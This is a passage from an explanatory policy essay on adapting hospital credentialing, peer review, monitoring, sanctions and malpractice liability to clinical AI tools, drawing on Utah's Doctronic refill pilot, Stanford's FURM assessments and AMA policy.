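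It makes sense to match the review to the change. A new screen layout probably needs no review. A new underlying model should at least go through the hospital's original tests again, and a new task or patient group warrants a new application. Repeat testing is easier with software than with surgeons, because the hospital can run every version on the same test cases but can't have a surgeon repeat the same operations. The hospital does need a contract that requires the vendor to disclose changes. In Utah, the stages of physician review are based on the number of patients, not the software version. Doctronic plans regular updates, so a new version could start at the stage an earlier one had reached.

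### Testing before anyone acts on the output

Focused professional practice evaluation (FPPE) has to take place while a physician treats patients, but a hospital can begin evaluating an AI tool before it affects anyone's care. Local validation often starts with past patients' records. The hospital can then run a silent trial, in which the tool processes current patients' data but clinicians do not see the output. Staff later compare the output with what happened to the patients. The trial exposes no patient to the tool's mistakes and can cover far more cases than a proctor could watch.

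A developer's own accuracy figures are not enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose an alert for a dangerous complication has 80% sensitivity, meaning it flags 80 of every 100 patients who have the complication, and 90% specificity, meaning it does not flag 90 of every 100 patients who don't have it. Two hospitals each run it on 1,000 patients.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 (20%) | 40 (4%) |
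| Correct alerts | 160 | 32 |
| False alerts | 80 | 96 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 67% | 25% |

The developer's measures, sensitivity and specificity, are the same at both hospitals, but three out of four alerts at Hospital B are false, and its nurses may start to ignore them. A national certificate reporting those measures would be correct at both hospitals but would not show how many of Hospital B's alerts are false. Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between hospitals. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI give the example of a tool developed mainly with data from younger, healthy patients that performs worse in older ones.

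Stanford Health Care requires an assessment of every AI system proposed for deployment there. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes these assessments, which are named for fair, useful and reliable AI models (FURM). The proposal may come from a clinician, a researcher or a vendor. A coordinator from the data science team runs the assessment, and specialists in medicine, finance, ethics and information technology each do part of the work.

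In the first stage, the team assesses whether the tool is worth using. It simulates the whole workflow, including how many patients the staff have time to see, because a correct prediction is useless if nobody can act on it. For Hospital B, the simulation would test whether staff could answer 128 alerts to reach 32 patients. The team also projects the costs and interviews developers, clinicians and patient representatives about ethical problems. In the second stage, it works out how to run the model on Stanford's systems and test it on past records. In the third, it designs the monitoring and the experiments that will measure the tool's effect after deployment.

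Each assessment ends in a report with a recommendation, which goes to the people who asked for the tool and to Stanford's leadership. The process only partly resembles privileging, since no credentials committee formally votes. Most of a FURM assessment is like a hospital's decision about whether to have a surgical robot at all, and only the third stage comes close to FPPE. Of the first six tools Stanford assessed, two had moved into planning and implementation. Cost or a shortage of staff can also hold a tool back, so the other four were not necessarily unsafe.

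### The first live cases

A silent trial cannot show how clinicians will respond to the output, so the tool eventually needs supervised use on patients. Utah's agreement sets out three stages of supervision. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before the renewal reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision after the renewal reaches the pharmacy. They then check 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

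Utah's first stage resembles proctoring, but the reviewer must authorize each prescription, whereas a proctor mainly observes. The reviewers are also Doctronic's own physicians, while a surgeon's proctor does not work for the surgeon.

The number of cases also matters. UC San Diego normally requires ten proctored procedures, which is weak evidence by itself. By a standard 95% confidence calculation, a surgeon who made no serious errors in ten cases could still have an error rate as high as 26%. Hospitals can accept so few cases because the surgeon has already had years of supervised training. An AI tool has not done a residency, so its trial has to provide more evidence. If the tool made no serious errors with 250 patients, and those patients were typical of later ones, the upper limit would fall to about 1.2%, which still allows about 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. With 192 drugs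 on the list, 250 patients may also include only one or two people taking a given drug, or none.

About three months into Utah's pilot of Doctronic's AI for prescription refills, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Doctronic rated its system's disagreements with clinicians as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. According to later figures reported by TechTarget, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician, and reviewing clinicians mostly agreed with its recommendations. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the data came from Doctronic's physicians. The state has started an independent review.

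The American College of Physicians objects that agreement with reviewers alone does not show that a tool is safe to work independently. Doctors sometimes notice that a patient is getting worse while handling a refill request. If a reviewer sees only the information the AI collected, the reviewer and the AI can miss the same warning sign, and the case counts as agreement. A stronger test would have some physicians question the patient themselves and decide before seeing the AI's recommendation.

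### Which hospitals can afford this

Many hospitals do less than the guidance asks. In a survey published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, Nong and colleagues found that 61% of hospitals using AI had tested it for accuracy, and 44% for bias, on their own data. The survey predates both the guidance and the certification, so practice may have improved since. Palmieri and colleagues attribute the shortfall largely to limited resources. They write that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and that a small community hospital is more likely to buy an off-the-shelf product and accept the vendor's assurances.

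Cohen, relying on what people at large hospital systems had told him, put the cost of properly vetting a complex new algorithm and its implementation at $300,000 to $500,000. This is a rough figure for demanding cases, not a survey average. Even if it is several times too high, the cost is still far more than the $600 to $800 it takes to reappoint a physician. Much of the difference reflects work that medical schools, residency programmes and licensing boards have already done and paid for by the time a physician applies.

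Cohen argues for sharing the work of evaluating AI tools, partly because it is wasteful for many hospitals to repeat the same evaluation and keep the results to themselves, as they do now. Cohen also argues that sharing would be fairer, because AI may help most in places that are short of specialists, which are the least able to pay for a review. Developers may also train models on data from patients across the country, many of whom would never benefit without sharing.

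He accepts that some of the review has to stay local, because the same system can produce very different results depending on a hospital's resources, staffing and training. Central review can also be slow. It would be reasonable for a shared body to check the developer's evidence, test accuracy on a common set of cases and look for bias between groups of patients. Each hospital would then check its own data feeds, what share of alerts are correct and whether its staff can respond to them.

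Hospitals could start sharing assessments of AI tools before any national body exists. A small hospital could rely on a large one's assessment under an agreement like those hospitals already use for telemedicine physicians. The small hospital would still need to run its own silent trial, which could take a while. To observe 100 patients with the condition in the invented example, Hospital A would need to run the alert on about 500 patients and Hospital B on about 2,500.

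## Monitoring, withdrawal and responsibility after approval

A tool that passes its silent trial and its first supervised cases can still get worse through drift, a shift in performance as patients, data, practice or the software change. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because Covid-19 had changed the hospital's patient mix and the alert was going off without good reason. Hospitals watch for decline in physicians through ongoing professional practice evaluation (OPPE), and they could run a version of it for software.

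### What a continuing review would measure

| Measure | What the hospital would look at | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The tool's output against later diagnoses or an independent reading | A successful warning can look like a false alarm |
| Overrides | How often clinicians reject the output, and who turns out to be right | A low rate may mean that clinicians have stopped checking |
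| Outcomes | Complications, deaths and delays among the tool's patients | Other changes in care affect the same outcomes |
| Subgroup differences | The same measures by age, sex, race or diagnosis | Small groups produce few cases |
| Drift | The same measures, and the incoming data, month by month | A stable average can hide a change in one group |

Accuracy is harder to measure once a tool is in use. If an alert prompts nurses to treat a patient early and the complication never develops, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record. A hospital can partly correct for this by having clinicians review a random sample of cases without seeing the tool's output.

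Averages can also hide a large rise in complications in a small group of patients. Suppose 500 of a tool's 10,000 patients belong to one group, and that group's complication rate rises from 2% to 10% while everyone else's stays at 2%. The overall rate rises only to 2.4%.

A department chief can judge clinical results but may not recognize a fault in the data feed. Writing on peer review and AI in *Professional Self-Regulation in Medicine*, Weiss and Richman suggest that the medical staff bring in technical experts after an error. Hospitals already ask biomedical engineers to inspect an infusion pump after a serious event to determine whether the operator made a mistake or the device failed. For routine monitoring, the data team could prepare the figures and the clinical department could interpret them, as long as someone involved has the authority to switch the tool off.

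Poor outcomes or complaints can trigger a focused review of a physician, and an AI tool should also get one after a significant change. The AMA adopted a policy of this kind in June 2026. According to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*, the association will advocate regular audits of AI-driven clinical review tools, including comprehensive annual reviews. Significant changes to models, training data or clinical guidelines may also trigger an audit. Guideline changes matter because a tool can keep giving the same advice, and stay as accurate on old cases, after doctors have changed what they recommend.

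Hospitals cannot give every AI tool the same attention. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, recommends monitoring the riskiest tools most intensively and documenting which model version is running, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. Hospitals need an inventory of their AI tools to do either. The Joint Commission asks hospitals seeking its voluntary certification to keep some kind of registry, but purchasing records alone may not be enough to build one, since an update can add AI functions to software the hospital already owns.

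In 2026, Gold introduced a resolution in the AMA's organized medical staff section that would have physicians look at individual cases as well. It asked the AMA to recommend regular physician-led meetings, perhaps weekly or monthly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care had involved AI recommendations since the previous meeting. The physicians would also discuss proposed treatments and any delayed consequences of earlier care. It is unclear whether the AMA adopted the resolution, and TechTarget does not mention it among the June policies.

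Such meetings could catch late harms that automated measures miss, but they could review every case only for tools with few cases. A tool that handles 10,000 patients a year produces about 190 cases a week. At five minutes each, the weekly meeting would last 16 hours. A busy hospital would have to review a sample, plus every case with a serious outcome.

### When a complication rate doubles

A rise in the complication rate is harder to detect when there are fewer cases. Suppose the acceptable rate is 2% and the rate doubles to 4%. A physician with 50 cases a year goes from one expected complication to two, which the department could easily attribute to chance. The table shows how often different rules would detect the change, assuming complications occur independently.

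| Who or what is under review | Rule | Flagged if the true rate is 4% | Flagged if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician, 50 cases | Two or more complications | 60% | 26% |
| Physician, 50 cases | Four or more complications | 14% | 2% |
| AI tool, 1,000 cases | 30 or more complications | 96% | 2% |

Neither rule works well for the physician, because the looser one flags a quarter of acceptable physicians and the stricter one misses most of those whose rate has doubled. OPPE would have this weakness even if a hospital collected every form on time.

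A tool used in 10,000 cases has 400 complications instead of the expected 200. That increase is too large to mistake for chance, but by then 200 more patients have suffered a complication, compared with one more for the physician. A hospital that checks after the first 1,000 cases would probably catch the problem after about 20 additional patients had been harmed. For software, therefore, frequent checks are more useful than a thorough annual review.

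The tool's 10,000 patients may be spread across many hospitals. If 100 hospitals treat 100 each, every hospital can expect four complications instead of two, and its reviewers are not much better off than those judging the physician. The extra cases help only if somebody combines the data. A fault in the tool affects patients in all 100 hospitals, whereas one surgeon's poor technique affects only that surgeon's patients.

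### Sanctions against a product

Hospitals can restrict physicians, require more training or remove their privileges. These measures work partly because they threaten the physician's career and partly because most doctors are distressed to learn that they have hurt someone. Software has no career or conscience, so the hospital has to put pressure on the revenue and reputation of the company behind it.

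| Action against a physician | Nearest equivalent for a tool | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted privileges | Disable some functions or exclude some patients | The software itself can enforce the limit |
| Renewed proctoring | A clinician checks each output before use | The hospital loses much of the time the tool saved |
| Coaching or coursework | The developer changes the model and the hospital retests it | One correction can reach every site, and so can a new fault |
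| Loss of privileges | The hospital switches the tool off | The vendor has contractual rights but no right to a peer hearing |
| Report to the National Practitioner Data Bank | A report to a regulator or safety body | Reporting depends on the type of product and the type of event |

Hospitals can in principle act faster against a tool than against a doctor. A physician who loses privileges over quality of care is entitled to a hearing because their livelihood is at stake. A hospital has no comparable reason to leave a faulty alert running while the vendor appeals.

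Switching the tool off may be harder if it is part of the hospital's record system. The Michigan case shows that it is sometimes possible, since Epic Systems supplied both the sepsis alert and the record system. But a vendor may not offer a separate switch for each function, and clinicians may have reorganized their work around the tool. The best time for a hospital to address this is before it signs the contract. Besides notice of updates, it could ask for the right to disable one function without disabling others and a way to return to an earlier version. According to Stanford HAI, Mello thinks hospitals have a strong bargaining position because so many vendors want to sell to them, often in exchange for patient data.

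A contract does not help a hospital that has no other way to provide the care. In Bergman's example of a rural health centre without physicians, switching off the AI would also end the service. The centre would need a backup, such as a telemedicine contract, before relying on the AI.

### Telling other hospitals

A hospital must report to the National Practitioner Data Bank if it restricts a physician's privileges for more than 30 days over competence or conduct. No similar rule requires a hospital to tell others when it switches off an AI tool for being inaccurate.

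The closest existing system is probably the FDA's public database of adverse events involving medical devices. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. This requirement excludes AI that does not meet the definition of a device, and it depends on someone noticing that the software contributed. A missed diagnosis can look like human error if nobody records what the tool recommended.

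The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommend confidential reporting, which could spread lessons more widely but is voluntary. Bressman and colleagues propose a public database of disciplined tools, which would be closer to the Data Bank but depends on a licensing system that does not exist.

Contracts can also prevent hospitals from warning each other. The AMA's standing policy, which Gold attached to his resolution, opposes "gag clauses", non-disclosure agreements that cover flaws, malfunctions or harm to patients. The AMA wants insurers to refuse payment for AI systems subject to such clauses, and whoever initiates or enforces a clause to be liable for any harm. Banning these clauses would be a fairly easy first step, since hospitals could then share what they already know.

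### How well peer review works for physicians

Privileging relies on physicians to judge each other's work. As Weiss and Richman describe it, a committee of physicians examines a bad outcome, usually with help from nurses, safety experts and lawyers. It compares what the doctor did with usual practice in the community, looking for gross deviations. Sometimes it also does a root cause analysis to trace the specific factors that led to the outcome. Colleagues understand local conditions, and they may speak more openly because the law keeps peer review material out of malpractice suits.

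The process has serious weaknesses. Reviewers are unpaid, and they may have to decide the future of a friend or of someone who refers patients to them. A national survey by DesRoches and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2010, found that 17% of physicians knew directly of an impaired or incompetent colleague, and about a third of those physicians had not reported the colleague. Public Citizen, a consumer group, found in 2009 that almost half of US hospitals had reported no restrictions of privileges to the National Practitioner Data Bank in its first 17 years. Some small hospitals may have had nothing to report, but that is unlikely to explain such a high share.

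Physicians have also used peer review against competitors. Weiss and Richman recount the case of Timothy Patrick, a doctor who won $2.2 million in an antitrust suit against William Burget and the Astoria Clinic. Doctors elsewhere then became less willing to serve as reviewers, and Congress passed a law protecting those who take part in good faith.

Other hospitals may learn little from even honest peer review, because it is kept confidential to encourage doctors to speak. Peer review also covers little of a hospital's work. Weiss and Richman estimate that a committee examines perhaps a few dozen bad outcomes a month, while the software that checks medication orders monitors thousands of entries a day.

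Some of these problems would be smaller with AI, because reviewers have no personal ties to the software and don't depend on it for referrals. But the executives who bought the tool and the department that asked for it may not want to find that it has failed, and a hospital that helped develop it may earn money from its sale. A reviewer from outside the department would still be useful.

### Whether AI will end peer review

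Weiss and Richman write that a hospital's medical staff could adapt its existing methods to AI, for example by requiring a physician to sign off on every AI decision or by monitoring each new use for a trial period, as it does with new colleagues. But Weiss and Richman think it more likely that AI will eventually make peer review obsolete.

Weiss and Richman argue that society lets physicians police themselves because only physicians were thought able to tell good care from bad. A model may combine information in ways that no physician would, and may find a better treatment than the published literature supports. A committee reviewing that decision would then have less expertise than the model. Weiss and Richman compare AI to "an uncooperative physician, one whose logic is impenetrable", and expect computer scientists and software engineers to take over much of the monitoring. Authority would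 move from the medical staff to the FDA and to national companies, which would be responsible for their tools much as Ford is for its cars.

A committee can find that patients treated with an AI tool do worse than similar patients without knowing how the model works, so the conclusion that human oversight must by definition be deficient goes too far. Hospitals already judge surgeons partly by their patients' outcomes, since surgeons cannot fully explain their judgment.

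The argument is stronger when the committee has to explain a single death. A physician can say what she saw and why she ruled out another diagnosis, and her colleagues can judge whether that was reasonable. If a model can't produce a reliable explanation for its recommendation, the committee may be unable to tell a faulty recommendation from a sound one that turned out badly. Peer review of AI would therefore have to rely more on rates across many patients than on discussion of single cases.

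Legal protection for monitoring records may also change. Weiss and Richman point out that internal documents about an error are open to discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, if they are not part of peer review. A hospital that gives monitoring to a separate AI committee could therefore create evidence for a future plaintiff, depending on state law. Bringing the committee under peer review might protect its records, but would make them harder to share with other hospitals using the same tool.

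### From negligent credentialing to negligent selection of software

US hospitals' legal responsibility for checking on their doctors is usually traced to *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, a 1965 Illinois Supreme Court decision. A college football player broke his leg, and a doctor at the hospital put it in a cast that cut off the circulation. Surgeons elsewhere later amputated the leg below the knee. The court upheld a judgment against the hospital itself, because the jury could have found that the nurses failed to monitor the leg properly or that the hospital should have required a consultation.

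Later courts applied similar reasoning to the decision to grant privileges. In *Johnson v. Misericordia Community Hospital* (1981), a Wisconsin hospital appointed a surgeon without checking his application. A check would have revealed that other hospitals had denied or restricted his privileges. The state's Supreme Court held that a patient must show that the hospital failed to use reasonable care, by the standard of the average hospital, in checking whether the doctor was competent.

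A patient harmed by AI could argue that the hospital had in effect hired the tool. Under this theory, the hospital had a duty to investigate the tool's earlier errors, find out who had certified it and keep reviewing it. Legal scholars who considered the theory in 2024 knew of no reported decision applying it to AI, and they warned that courts might think it treats software too much like a person.

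The standard of the average hospital is also hard to apply because hospitals have not settled on a customary way to vet AI. *Darling* offers a possible answer, since the court let the jury consider accreditation standards and the hospital's own bylaws as evidence of what the hospital should have done. A plaintiff could try to use the Joint Commission's AI guidance in the same way, even though it is voluntary. A hospital that adopted a strict AI policy and then ignored it would be in a particularly weak position.

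Courts can also reach a similar result without treating the tool as a practitioner. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital* (1996), patients sued over defective jaw implants. A New Mexico appeals court refused to hold the hospital strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for a product the physician had chosen, but left open whether the hospital had a duty to investigate the implants' safety. The court worried that a hospital would only duplicate the FDA's work with far less data. That concern is weaker for the many AI tools that the FDA never reviews, though a small hospital would still have little data.

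### Who pays when a tool harms a patient

Physicians currently carry much of the legal risk. A doctor who follows the accepted standard of care is usually safe from a malpractice claim, whatever the AI advised, while one who follows an unusual AI recommendation that harms the patient is likely to be liable. Physicians therefore have a reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. This protects patients from some bad advice, but it also means that doctors ignore some recommendations that would have helped.

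Hospitals can also be liable, both for their own negligence and for that of their employees. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, said health care providers remain the liable party in most states when they use an AI tool. Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, quotes him describing a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI developers over who will control and be responsible for AI agents.

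Patients often find it harder to recover money from the developer. *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that courts have been reluctant to treat standalone software as a product, especially when it only informs or advises. Strict liability for defects applies to products, so patients often have to prove negligence instead. Stanford HAI (2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, in and outside health care. Plaintiffs struggle partly because they cannot inspect how the model works. A model may also work well for some groups of patients and badly for others, which makes it hard to prove that anyone should have foreseen a particular error.

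Contracts can protect developers further. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are now concluding that AI companies are responsible for what their systems do. He was speaking of AI generally, so his view does not necessarily conflict with the law firm's account of health software.

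The AMA wants to move more of the responsibility away from physicians. In an issue brief published in late October 2026, it assigned distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the health care organizations that deploy AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) notes that the brief also criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses. Such clauses typically require one party to a contract to cover the other's legal losses, so a hospital could have to pay for a defect in the vendor's software.

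This division follows the principle in the AMA's standing policy that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent the harm. Under the policy, developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses and carry insurance. An organization should be liable if it requires physicians to use a tool and this prevents them from reducing the risk.

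In November the AMA called for much of this to become federal and state law. Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants to protect physicians from liability when AI they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants to require AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

The AMA represents the physicians this plan would protect, but the principle is sensible for hidden defects. A physician who receives a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results may have no way to check what data the system used. The principle is harder to apply when the physician could have noticed the mistake. The AMA insists that physicians direct the tools and be able to override them, and a physician with that power should presumably answer for some failures to use it.

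The plan also does not settle who will do the monitoring. According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how systems perform, because flaws in opaque systems are hard to find. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

Insurance might encourage some companies to do more. Tanner reports that Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance for its prescription renewals, which Anderson sees as a possible sign that technology companies will accept shared liability. An insurer that pays for a tool's errors has reason to ask for performance data before it sets a price, and a hospital could ask for the same data. The AMA's proposals on physician protection and developer insurance need to pass together. If legislators enacted only the physician protection, a patient injured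 by a tool whose developer had a contract like the one in Alabama might be able to sue only the hospital.
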